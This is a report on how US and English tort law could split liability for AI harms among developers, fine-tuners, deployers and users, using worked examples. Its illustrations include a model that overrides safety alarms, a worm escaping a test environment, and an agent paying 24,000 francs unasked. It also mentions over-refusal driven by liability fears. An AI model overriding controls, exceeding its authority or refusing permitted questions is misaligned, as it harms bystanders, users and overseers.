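# Apportioning Liability for AI Harms among Developers, Fine-tuners, Deployers and Users

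## The parties, the harms and the legal terms

The law of liability for AI harms determines who pays when an AI system injures a person or damages property. Courts in the United States mostly apply the general law of civil wrongs, which judges developed case by case long before anyone sold an AI system. One firm seldom builds an AI system alone. One company trains a foundation model, a large model that others can adapt to many different tasks. A second may train it further, a third may build it into a product, and a user then gives it instructions. After an accident, a court has to decide which of these parties pay, and how much. That decision determines what the victim receives. It also affects what firms do before any accident, since a company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it. It is far from obvious that the current rules give the company that trained the foundation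 model such a reason.

### The four roles

The developer is the firm that trains the foundation model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The fine-tuner trains an existing model further, or otherwise modifies it, before deployment. The deployer is the business that puts the system into service, for itself or its customers, and the user is the person who gives it instructions.

Each party has only part of the relevant information. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as knowing their models' limitations and failure modes but not how others will use the models. Developers control training, pre-release testing and built-in safeguards. This gives them a good deal of control because, as *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) notes, applications can inherit a security flaw from the underlying model.

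According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuner can work without knowing how the developer built the model, and the developer need not know what the fine-tuning is for. The fine-tuner may also have only partial access, for instance when it trains the model through the developer's online interface and never holds a copy. It can still change the model a lot. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 per cent of the original training, and cites research in which fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. The paper found surprisingly few verified cases of real harm from a modified model, perhaps partly because the link is hard to prove.

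Deployers know the setting because they choose the application's design and the context in which people encounter it, but they are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. Users know best what they are using the system for, and can often avoid harm with little effort by checking an output or keeping the system away from high-stakes work. They tend not to know about failures that someone further up the chain has already noticed. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why that knowledge does not reach them. Firms keep it to themselves, probably for commercial confidentiality; a firm may not realise that it has created a risk; or the risk may come from the way several firms' components interact, and so appear only once the system is running. The third reason is the awkward one for a court, because nobody had any knowledge to pass on.

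The labels for these parties vary between texts. The EU's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the firm that uses the system professionally a "deployer". Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for whoever adapts the model to a specific purpose, including the fine-tuner. Williams and colleagues call the fine-tuner a "downstream developer".

One company can also fill several roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI both supplies models and runs a chatbot. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Google, which develops models through Google DeepMind, deploys them through its Gemini app, sells cloud computing and supplies data from YouTube. When the developer and deployer are the same company, the division of blame between those two roles doesn't matter, because the company bears both shares.

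Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services, chip makers, and data suppliers such as Scale AI are further removed from the harm. Cen and colleagues extracted relationships among about 9,700 such organisations from some 13,000 public documents. A victim might try to sue some of these suppliers, and van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, think that liability could usefully reach them. This report concentrates on developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users, who are closer to the harm and raise enough difficulties on their own.

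### A $10 million accident

Suppose an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, runs the equipment at a factory. It pushes a boiler past its limit, and the explosion wrecks the plant next door, costing the neighbour $10 million.

All four parties contributed to the boiler's failure. The developer released the model although its own tests had shown that the model sometimes overrides alarms to reach a target. The fine-tuner trained it on industrial control data, which weakened its tendency to stop and ask. The deployer connected it to live equipment without a fixed pressure limit. The user, a small company that operates the factory, told the agent to make up lost production and left the control room empty. The boiler would have held if any one of these failings had not occurred. Nobody can trace the loss of a particular wall or machine next door to the fine-tuner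 alone. Lawyers call such a loss an indivisible injury, which is a single loss with several causes, no part of which can be traced to just one of them.

A jury hears the case and assigns each party a fault share, which is a percentage of the responsibility. (How juries arrive at such figures is a subject of its own.)

| Party | Fault share | Share of the $10 million | What it can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
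| Developer | 20% | $2.0 million | All of it |
| Fine-tuner | 15% | $1.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Deployer | 25% | $2.5 million | All of it |
| User | 40% | $4.0 million | Nothing |

The percentages compare how badly each party behaved and how closely that behaviour bears on the accident. They do not measure how much of the damage each party caused, because each caused all of it, in the sense that the explosion would not have happened without its failing. The last column matters just as much as the percentages, because the fine-tuner and the user together owe $5.5 million and can pay only $0.5 million. Either the neighbour goes without the other $5 million or the developer and the deployer pay it.

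### What the neighbour has to prove

The neighbour has no contract with any of the four parties, so its claim lies in tort. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or to property. American tort law is mostly state law, so the answer can differ from state to state. The four parties may well have contracts with each other that determine who finally bears a loss, but those contracts do not bind the neighbour.

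The usual claim is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care. The neighbour must show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and failed to meet that duty, and that this failure caused a harm the law recognises. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.

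Under strict liability the defendant pays even if it took every care. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, of which storing explosives in a populated area is the standard case. Training and releasing a very capable model could conceivably qualify, in the view of van der Merwe and colleagues, but courts are reluctant to lengthen the list, and they seldom apply the rule to a maker whose dangerous object has already left its hands. (A developer that runs the model on its own servers arguably never lets go of it. Little if any case law tests the point.)

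Product liability is the other form, and it is more promising for the neighbour. The plaintiff must prove that the product was defective when a commercial seller sold it and that the defect caused the injury, but need not prove carelessness. A defect may be a manufacturing error, an unsafe design or an inadequate warning. Claims about an AI model will nearly always concern design or warnings, for which the test is often close to whether the maker was careful.

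Whether a model is a "product" depends on the jurisdiction and, to a degree, on the year. In May 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues judged that American courts mostly did not treat software as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that in English law the Consumer Protection Act 1987 similarly covers AI inside a robot or an automated machine but probably not pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the Act. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive goes further and extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Neither the English Act nor the Directive would help this neighbour, though, because both exclude damage to property used only for business.

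Causation has two parts. Under the usual "but for" test, a defendant's conduct is a factual cause if the injury would not have happened without it. Every party meets this test in the boiler case, so each is a factual cause of the whole $10 million. The test does not work as well if any two of the four failings would have burst the boiler and all four were present. Removing one would then make no difference, so strictly speaking nobody is a "but for" cause. Courts do not let everyone escape liability on that ground. English judges, for example, may ask instead whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage.

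Proximate cause is a further limit. The link between the conduct and the injury must be direct enough for the law to count it, which in practice usually means that the defendant could have foreseen harm of this kind. Developers will mainly contest this point, often by pointing to what somebody else did with the model. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, an account by Lavy, Munden and colleagues of how existing law applies. In Whittaker's summary, a foundation model developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of a general-purpose model. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes the same document as finding it "highly likely" that a developer, a deployer or both would be liable for harm that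 an AI causes by acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The boiler case fits both descriptions. The developer may never have imagined its model controlling a boiler, but it knew that the model overrode alarms, and a court would have to decide which of those facts counts.

A neighbour that proves all this receives damages, a sum of money meant to restore it to its position before the harm. In this case, the damages are $10 million. Courts occasionally add punitive damages for outrageous conduct. The agent itself owes nothing, since an AI system is not a legal person. A California law, AB 316, stops a defendant from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own.

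### Three different questions about cause

Everyone knows who was involved in the boiler case, but in other cases this is uncertain. Discussions of AI liability often treat three questions as one, though they require different doctrines.

1. How do known contributors split a loss? This is the boiler case. Under several liability each defendant owes the victim only its own share. Under joint and several liability the victim can make any one of them pay everything, and that defendant must then recover the others' shares through a claim called contribution.
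2. Which of several similar firms caused the loss? Suppose that five developers sell near-identical agents and the explosion destroyed every record of which one ran the boiler. Market-share liability is the doctrine for this. When nobody can tell whose product did the harm, the makers pay in proportion to their sales.
3. Did an AI system cause the loss at all? Suppose that the boiler was old and might have burst that night under human control. The answer here, where a court accepts it, is proportional liability: the defendant pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it caused the loss.

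Comparative responsibility, market-share liability and proportional liability for uncertain causation are easy to confuse because each yields a percentage. Suppose a firm pays $2.5 million of a $10 million loss. A jury may have found it 25 per cent responsible for an accident it certainly helped to cause. It may hold 25 per cent of a market and have had nothing to do with this accident. Or there may be a 25 per cent chance that its system caused the loss and a 75 per cent chance that no AI did, in which case it would pay nothing under the ordinary rule, which requires causation to be more likely than not. The firm pays the same amount in each case, but the evidence differs, and so does what the firm could have done to pay less. An argument for market-share liability is therefore not, by itself, an argument for making a known developer cover a bankrupt user's share.

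Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a thief who uses an AI system to steal somebody's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved. If she does, she still has to find out whose model it was before a court can divide the loss between the thief and the developer.

### What liability is for, and where it strains

Compensation makes the victim whole after a harm, while deterrence gives people a reason to avoid causing it. Tort law serves both, along with punishment, and consumer advocates defend strong product liability on both grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014). But either can exist without the other. If a public fund pays the neighbour its $10 million and charges no one, the neighbour is fully compensated but the developer has no new reason to fix its model. A fine paid to the state gives the developer that reason but leaves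 the neighbour uncompensated. Several US senators relied on deterrence when they proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

Two kinds of harm make both aims harder to achieve. A catastrophic harm is a loss so large that one firm may be unable to pay for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a developer that has its model write a sophisticated computer worm during testing. The worm escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines worldwide. At an assumed $1,000 a machine, ten million machines make a $10 billion loss, which would bankrupt most companies, though perhaps not the largest developers. Once losses exceed what the firm can pay, victims go uncompensated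 for the rest, and the threat of a bigger judgment gives the firm no further reason to take care.

A diffuse harm is a large total made up of small losses to many people. Suppose criminals use a model to write convincing scam messages and take $200 each from a million people. The losses total $200 million, but hardly anyone will hire a lawyer over $200. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that the use of AI for scams and fraud is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or serious it is are still limited.

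There is some evidence that companies do not expect to pay for harms spread this widely. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk disclosures that the companies involved had filed with the US securities regulator. These filings must cover whatever a reasonable investor would think important, so they are a rough guide to what a company expects to cost it money. They covered the type of risk in 67 per cent of system failures, but in only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. Unlike a million small thefts, many of these societal harms involve no loss that anyone could claim for. In both cases, though, no single victim is in a position to hold the company to account, which is how Allmendinger and colleagues explain the gap.

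## What a liability rule must do to make a developer careful

A developer that pays for a precaution gets back only the fall in its own expected payments. If the precaution spares strangers a loss that the developer would never have had to cover, liability gives it no reason to bother. (It may still act out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but it would have those motives without any liability rule.)

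A liability rule can make a developer careful only if three conditions hold. The developer's payments must track the risk it adds, so that they fall when it makes the model safer. The developer must be able to pay. And victims must bring claims and win them. If any one condition fails, the incentive is spoiled. For example, even if the rule assigns the developer a well-chosen share of liability, the developer pays nothing when nobody brings a claim.

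### A $30 million precaution

Suppose a developer is about to release a model that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion harm. More testing and better safeguards would cost $30 million and cut the chance to 1 per cent. The expected harm, which is the chance multiplied by the loss, would fall from $200 million to $100 million. Society would gain $100 million for $30 million, so the developer ought to spend the money.

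Whether the developer takes the precaution depends on the liability rule. Suppose that it shares liability with other parties and that its part is 20 per cent, or $2 billion if the harm occurs. Under strict liability it owes this share however careful it was, so it expects to pay $40 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. The precaution costs $30 million and saves only $20 million, so the developer declines it. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing, provided that the court treats the precaution as part of reasonable care. Spending $30 million then saves the developer an expected $40 million, so it takes the precaution.

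| Rule | Expected payments without the precaution | Expected payments with it | Saving | Does the developer spend $30 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for the whole loss | $200 million | $100 million | $100 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, fixed 20% share | $40 million | $20 million | $20 million | No |
| Negligence, fixed 20% share | $40 million | $0 | $40 million | Yes |

More generally, the developer will spend up to s × (p − q) × H on a precaution under strict liability and up to s × p × H under negligence, where s is the developer's share, H is the harm, and p and q are the chances of harm without and with the precaution. In this example, the developer needs a share above 30 per cent to invest under strict liability, but only above 15 per cent under negligence. The gap between the rules is widest for precautions that remove a small part of the risk, and there is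 no gap for a precaution that removes all of it.

The $40 million figure for negligence rests on a generous view of causation. Half of these disasters would have happened even with the precaution, and a careless developer could argue that its carelessness did not cause those. If courts could tell which ones they were, the developer's expected payment would drop to $20 million, and it would decline to take the precaution under negligence too. The case for negligence therefore also depends on what happens to the shares when the other parties are careful.

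### How sharing weakens each rule

Economists studied shared liability long before foundation models existed. *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (Landes and Posner, 1980) gave an early economic analysis of harms caused by several tortfeasors (people who commit torts). *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) then showed that several of the rules common-law courts used to divide damages were inefficient. The argument is easiest to follow in the simple model that Kornhauser and Revesz later used to summarise it in *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998).

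Two firms, Row and Column, dump waste in the same landfill. Dumping is profitable, a leak would harm somebody else, and each extra ton adds more damage than the one before. Under strict liability, each firm pays for the damage in proportion to the waste it dumped. Suppose the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total tonnage. If each firm dumps ten tons, the damage is $400,000 and each owes $200,000. If Column dumps an eleventh ton, the damage rises by $41,000 but Column's bill rises by only $31,000. Row pays the other $10,000, although it dumped no more than before. Both firms therefore dump too much, since each pays only part of the damage its extra waste adds. Making them jointly and severally liable doesn't help as long as both can pay, because the victim already recovers the full damage.

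Now suppose the rule is negligence with joint and several liability, and the legal limit on dumping is the level that is best for society. If Row keeps to the limit and Column exceeds it, Column is the only careless firm and owes all the extra damage. Its extra profit can't cover that bill, since otherwise a higher limit would have been better for society. So Column complies. The two firms can't profitably exceed the limit together either. Between them they would owe all the extra damage, which is more than their combined extra profit, so at least one of them would do better by complying. The only stable outcome is that both are careful and neither pays, so the formula for dividing damages is never used.

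Sharing damages weakens strict liability more than negligence because under strict liability a careful firm still pays part of the cost of another firm's carelessness, while under negligence it pays nothing. So under negligence, if the fine-tuner, deployer and user have all been careful, a developer that skips the $30 million precaution bears the full $100 million of added expected harm, even on the narrow view of causation.

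Kornhauser and Revesz find that the result fails under several liability, because Column pays only in proportion to its waste and the victim cannot collect the remainder from a careful Row. They assume that the court attributes part of the damage to a firm that did nothing wrong. If a jury assigned fault only to careless parties, it would put 100 per cent on Column, and the problem would mostly disappear. The outcome is less clear when everybody was careless, as in the boiler accident. Rational firms would avoid this in the model, but it does happen, and a developer that expects it will plan on paying something like its fixed 20 per cent.

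Strict liability could give the right incentive if each party paid for all the damage it added, a rule that Kornhauser and Revesz credit to the economists Miceli and Segerson. But the payments would then total more than the victim lost. In the boiler case, where the explosion would not have happened without all four failings, the four parties would each owe $10 million for a $10 million loss.

### Whether prices can repair the incentive

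The 20 per cent example leaves out the other parties' interest in the precaution. They bear 80 per cent of the liability, so under strict liability the precaution would save them a total of $80 million, and they ought to be willing to pay the developer $30 million to take it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market where this sort of payment can happen. One developer sells access to its model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that run customer-service chatbots. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms then add safety training of their own and compete for customers. Accidents become rarer as the training data grow. In the basic version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents, but the developer still has a reason to invest because a safer model commands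 a higher fee. It may invest too little, though, because bargaining gives it only part of the gain. The firms would collectively be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

Tsoy extends the model to make the developer liable as well. If a regulator merely splits an existing liability between the developer and the firms, neither investment in safety nor profits change, because the developer passes its share on through a higher fee. This result ought to worry anyone who puts much weight on the exact division of damages. New liability, on top of what the firms already bear, raises safety spending when that spending can prevent most of the accidents, but can lower it when most of the costs are unavoidable and only reduce profits.

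This result probably does not carry over very far to the $10 billion harm. In the extension, the developer and each firm bargain over both the fee and the firm's safety spending, and everyone who bears liability is party to a bargain and can pay. A user with no assets, like the one that ran the boiler, has no reason to pay extra for a safer AI model because it will never pay the damages. The bargaining model also leaves out catastrophic risks and deals with frequent, minor errors such as bad advice about a cancelled booking. For such errors between solvent firms, the developer's exact share of liability may matter less than lawyers suppose.

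Which parties the law covers could still matter a good deal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that where several parties can each reduce a harm, a rule that leaves one of them free of liability invites that party to underinvest in preventing it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how a badly placed rule might even reduce safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose system, a specialist adapts it, and the two share the revenue, which grows with the safety of the final product.

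In the simplest case, both firms face the same costs and split the revenue equally. Each adds 0.25 units of safety, so the product reaches 0.5. A regulator then requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.49. The product already exceeds that floor, but the developer can now make more money by investing nothing and leaving the specialist to supply the whole 0.49. The product ends up slightly less safe, and the specialist pays for all of its safety. Floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist would instead double the original level of safety and leave both firms better off. Neither firm would have invested that much without an assurance that the other would do its part.

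Laufer and colleagues model regulation, but a standard of care that courts enforced only against deployers and fine-tuners would work in much the same way. Tsoy does not find the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues do, and attributes the difference to their model's simpler costs and its treatment of competition and bargaining. Backfiring is therefore possible but depends on the details of the market, and nobody has yet measured which model fits the AI industry better.

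### When courts cannot judge care

The result for negligence depends on strong assumptions. Kornhauser and Revesz assume that both firms are solvent, that the victim sues them together, and that nobody settles. (The comparison changes if one of the firms cannot pay.) Most importantly, they assume that the court sets the standard of care at the best level for society and can tell whether each firm met it.

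For a foundation model, both parts of that last assumption are doubtful. Suppose the legal standard is right, but courts recognise a careless developer only half the time. Skipping the $30 million precaution then costs the developer an expected $20 million in liability, so it skips the precaution. With a 20 per cent share, courts have to catch carelessness more than 75 per cent of the time before the precaution pays, and more often still if they also blame careful developers by mistake. If the legal standard does not include the precaution at all, skipping it costs the developer nothing.

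*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) supports negligence but acknowledges that reasonable care may be hard to define. People have tried for years, without success, to settle what counts as reasonable practice in ordinary software development. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its AI risk framework a lack of consensus on how to measure the qualities the framework recommends. Choi suggests that courts might borrow the standard they apply to doctors, who are liable only when they depart from an established custom of their profession. That standard would be easier to apply and would catch obviously bad practice, but it would not push developers to take the $30 million precaution in an industry where none of them takes it.

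Under strict liability, the court never has to decide what the developer should have done. If the developer bears the whole loss, a $30 million precaution that saves it $100 million is worth taking even if victims win only about a third of their cases. Negligence therefore works better when damages are divided, while strict liability works better when courts can't evaluate an AI company's safety work. Which weakness is worse depends on facts about courts that few people have had a chance to collect.

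There are other arguments for strict liability. According to Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, economic studies tend to find that developers can avoid harm more cheaply than anyone else in the chain, and supporters of strict liability also expect it to be more predictable and to reduce litigation. *Acting with AI* (2026) defends a fault-based approach but accepts that strict liability compensates victims better where evidence of how a person and an AI system interacted is unavailable. On deterrence, Choi points out that strict liability makes use of a developer's superior knowledge only if the developer has some. If nobody knows how to prevent a failure at reasonable cost, the rule only penalizes releasing the model, an effect that people who think AI is not ready for release would want.

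*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) gives the fullest defence of negligence. It concedes that proving carelessness may cost victims too much and proposes changing the rules of evidence. If a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide, a jury could find the developer careless without further proof. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had taken care. Under either version, courts would catch a larger share of careless developers, though mainly for harms where the misbehaviour is obvious from the outside. A model that subtly helps a criminal may not seem to have malfunctioned.

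### When the release itself is the danger

Under negligence, a developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for any harm its model still causes. In the running example, the careful developer still releases a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in harm, or $100 million in expected harm. Suppose the release earns the developer $60 million after the cost of the precaution, and nobody else benefits. Society then has an expected loss of $40 million, but under negligence the developer still releases the model. Under strict liability for the whole loss, it would expect to pay $100 million and would hold the model back.

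Economists call this the difference between care and activity levels. Ramakrishnan illustrates it with a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shops because it is prettier. The driver may drive perfectly, yet every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Few judges would let a jury call the detour negligent, whereas strict liability would make the driver weigh the view against the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, whose argument Ramakrishnan reports and disputes, argues similarly that some frontier AI failures come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a reasonable precaution that the developer left out.

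Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers say instead that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the family of a teenager who had killed himself sued it. This is a good answer to the claim that negligence can never apply to the decision to release a model, but it gives less reason to expect that courts will hold developers liable. A model with a small chance of causing disaster is useful to nearly everyone who uses it, unlike a drug that nobody should take,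 and Ramakrishnan accepts that courts sometimes refuse to let juries decide such questions.

The model's usefulness is also the main argument against strict liability. Suppose the same release gives users and the public $200 million of benefits that the developer cannot charge for. Society would now gain a net $160 million, but strict liability for the whole loss would still stop the release, because the developer weighs only its own $60 million gain against $100 million in liability. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for foundation models, since a general-purpose technology tends to benefit many people who never pay its maker. The problem would also affect smaller decisions. A developer that is strictly liable whenever somebody misuses information about safe doses of a common medicine may train its model to refuse far too many questions from people who need that information.

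Strict liability would also make developers liable for harms caused mostly by someone else in the chain. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed as a result. If the developer had to pay even though it had no reason to distrust the university, it might stop supplying models for such work.

Supporters of strict liability, including Weil and the economist Steven Shavell, usually reply that the rule should stay and the government should subsidise whatever produces the wider benefits. Ramakrishnan doubts this would work, since a general subsidy does not change a developer's reasons for blocking a particular answer. Only a subsidy aimed at particular capabilities in particular circumstances would, and no agency is likely to run one soon. A narrower proposal would apply strict liability only to abnormally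 dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would not cover answers to medical questions, but courts would still have to decide which capabilities are abnormally dangerous. An AI system that can attack power grids unaided would presumably qualify. It is less clear whether one that finds weaknesses in complicated code would, since defenders need that ability as much as attackers do. Ramakrishnan argues that a court could draw the line only by weighing risks against benefits, which it would do more openly under negligence. This argument is persuasive for borderline capabilities, though a legislature could still list a few extreme ones.

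Ramakrishnan adds that negligence gives a better incentive than strict liability when the possible loss exceeds everything the developer owns, and that it rewards a developer less for hiding evidence. Suppose a developer can either run its model on its own servers, where it can keep logs, or publish the model's weights, the numbers that anyone needs to run a copy. After a cyberattack, victims will find it harder to prove which model the attackers used if the weights were public. The developer gains from being hard to trace under either rule, but only negligence carries an offsetting risk, which is that a jury may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

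Neither negligence nor strict liability removes a developer's incentive to avoid looking for risks. An internal test that reveals a danger can help prove causation, and it can expose the developer to punitive damages for having known about the danger. Ramakrishnan regards this as a flaw in tort liability that choosing between the two rules cannot fix, and concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check developers' safety work before any harm occurs.

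## How courts and juries set shares of fault

The calculations so far took the developer's 20 per cent share as given. In an American trial, a jury usually sets that share under rules known as comparative responsibility or comparative fault. The rules specify which parties the jurors compare and list a few factors to consider, but they provide no formula for turning the evidence into percentages. A developer weighing a precaution therefore has to guess how a jury will judge its conduct, possibly years later.

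### What the jurors do

Jurors first decide who is legally responsible. They then divide 100 per cent of the fault among the responsible parties, including the victim if the victim was also careless. In Colorado, for example, the jury records the total loss and each party's percentage separately in a special verdict, and the judge calculates the damages from those figures.

Section 8 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* is an influential guide to the second step. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Restatement in 2000. Section 8 lists two factors, without assigning weights to them. The first is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it, and whether it intended harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and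 the harm.

In the boiler case, the developer knew that its model overrode alarms but was several steps away from the explosion, while the user knew less but was much closer. A jury that gave more weight to knowledge could easily have swapped their shares, assigning 40 per cent to the developer and 20 per cent to the user, and it would be hard to call either jury wrong.

The Restatement uses the word "responsibility" because jurors sometimes have to compare a careless person with a company that is strictly liable and may have taken every care. That comparison complicates the case for strict liability, which is meant to let courts hold a developer liable without judging its safety work. If other parties share the loss, the jurors still need some view of the developer's conduct to set its percentage.

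For AI agents, the log of instructions, approvals and actions may be the best evidence of who did what. *Acting with AI* discusses a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. Under the paper's approach, the developer or deployer may be liable if the system let the agent commit money without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If the user knowingly authorized the agent to pay, he may bear some of the fault. A log would show which of these happened.

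The developer or deployer usually decides what the log contains. *Acting with AI* proposes that courts treat a missing or selective log as evidence against the party that controlled it. Without some such rule, a developer could lower its expected share of fault by recording less.

### When the victim was careless too

Suppose the neighbour had stacked fuel drums against the wall it shared with the factory, and the jury assigns it 10 per cent of the responsibility for the $10 million loss. Under pure comparative negligence, the neighbour can recover the other $9 million. Under contributory negligence, an older rule that Maryland and a few other states keep, it recovers nothing because any fault defeats the claim. Many states compromise by reducing the victim's damages in proportion to its fault but barring the claim once its share reaches a threshold, usually 50 or 51 per cent.

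These thresholds could matter a good deal in AI cases because the injured person has often acted on the system's output. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked mock jurors about a man with kidney disease who received an AI-written diet plan from a friend, along with the friend's own suggestion to fast once a week. The plan came with a warning to consult a doctor, which the man ignored. On average, the mock jurors put 64.3 per cent of the fault on him. On a $100,000 medical bill, he could then recover at most $35,700 under pure comparative negligence and nothing in a state with a 50 per cent bar.

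A bar of this kind sharply increases a developer's incentive to shift fault to the victim near the threshold. If a jury puts the victim's fault at 50 per cent instead of 49, the defendants save about half the loss, and a prominent warning is an inexpensive way to try to get that result.

### Parties who are not in court

Someone who shares the blame may be bankrupt, abroad or unidentified, or may have already settled. States differ on whether the jury can assign that person a percentage of fault, and the rule determines who bears that person's share.

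Colorado lets the jury assign a share of fault to people who are not defendants. Under *Civil liability cases*, a section of the Colorado Revised Statutes, a defendant normally has 90 days from the start of the case to give notice that someone else was at fault. The notice must name that person, or identify them as well as the circumstances allow, and briefly explain why the defendant believes they were at fault. The jury can also assign fault to anyone who has settled with the victim. Each defendant then pays only its own percentage of the damages, except where defendants consciously conspired.

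Suppose the fine-tuner in the boiler case has vanished. If the jury can still assign it 15 per cent, the neighbour does not recover that $1.5 million, and the developer owes $2 million as before. If the jury has to leave the fine-tuner off the form and spread the 15 per cent over the other three in proportion to their shares, the developer's share rises to about 23.5 per cent, or $2.35 million.

American lawyers call the tactic of blaming an absent party the empty chair defence. It works partly because nobody is in court to defend that party. In Colorado, a jury's finding about an absent party's fault does not bind that party, so a victim who later finds the fine-tuner has to prove the case again, and the second jury may assign the fine-tuner a lower percentage of fault.

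The tactic looks especially useful to a developer whose model helped a criminal. A thief or hacker intended the harm, and intent is one of the factors jurors consider under section 8. The criminal will also often be impossible to find. States disagree about whether jurors should compare intentional wrongdoing with carelessness at all. Where jurors do compare them, a developer can expect a small share of the fault for the harms its safeguards against misuse are meant to prevent.

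### Shares by blame and shares by cause

A different approach would ignore blame and divide the loss by causal contribution alone. A standard way to do this is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort and which works equally well for losses. The method treats the parties' failings as if they occurred one at a time, and charges each party with the extra loss caused by adding its failing to the earlier ones. Each party's share is its average charge over every possible order of the failings.

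In a hypothetical cold store managed by an AI agent, the developer's failing alone would have spoiled $2 million of stock, the deployer's alone would have done no harm, and the two together spoiled $10 million. If the developer's failing is counted first, it adds $2 million and the deployer's adds $8 million. If the deployer's is counted first, it adds nothing and the developer's adds $10 million. Averaged over the two orders, the developer's share is $6 million and the deployer's is $4 million.

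Suppose a $6 million loss required the developer's failing plus a mistake by either the deployer or the user, and all three were careless. Their three failings can be added in six different orders. In each order, one party's failing completes the cause and adds the entire loss.

| Order of failings | Who adds the $6 million |
|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, user | Deployer |
| Developer, user, deployer | User |
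| Deployer, developer, user | Developer |
| Deployer, user, developer | Developer |
| User, developer, deployer | Developer |
| User, deployer, developer | Developer |

In four of the six orders, the loss first occurs when the developer is added, so the developer owes $4 million and the others owe $1 million each. This method gives a large share to a flaw that many different downstream mistakes can turn into an accident, which seems right for a foundation model.

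The boiler case comes out differently because every failing was necessary. There is no harm until the last failing is added, so that failing adds the whole $10 million. Each of the four parties comes last in six of the 24 possible orders, so each owes 25 per cent. The Shapley value gives equal shares whenever every contribution was necessary, regardless of the number of parties. The jury's figures of 20, 15, 25 and 40 per cent therefore cannot come from causal contribution in this sense.

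American jurors do not calculate anything like this, and courts would have good reason to hesitate to ask them to. With four parties, the court would have to know how large the loss would have been under each of 16 combinations of failings. The method also treats a deliberate saboteur and a forgetful technician alike if both were necessary for the loss.

The Shapley value faces the trade-off from the landfill model when it is used as an incentive. Its payments add up to the actual loss, so the boiler's developer would owe only $2.5 million of the $10 million it could have prevented. If the deployer had brought in a separate installer whose failing was also necessary for the loss, each party's share would have dropped to 20 per cent, although the AI model would have been just as dangerous.

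Dividing liability by blame has a similar defect. If the factory's operator had been drunk as well as absent, a jury might have raised the user's share to 60 per cent and cut everyone else's, again with no change in the model. Under either method, what a developer pays depends on who else was involved, and under the jury's method it also depends on how badly those people behaved. A negligence rule removes this problem only for a developer that expects the jury to find it careful.

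### What mock jurors do with blame for the AI

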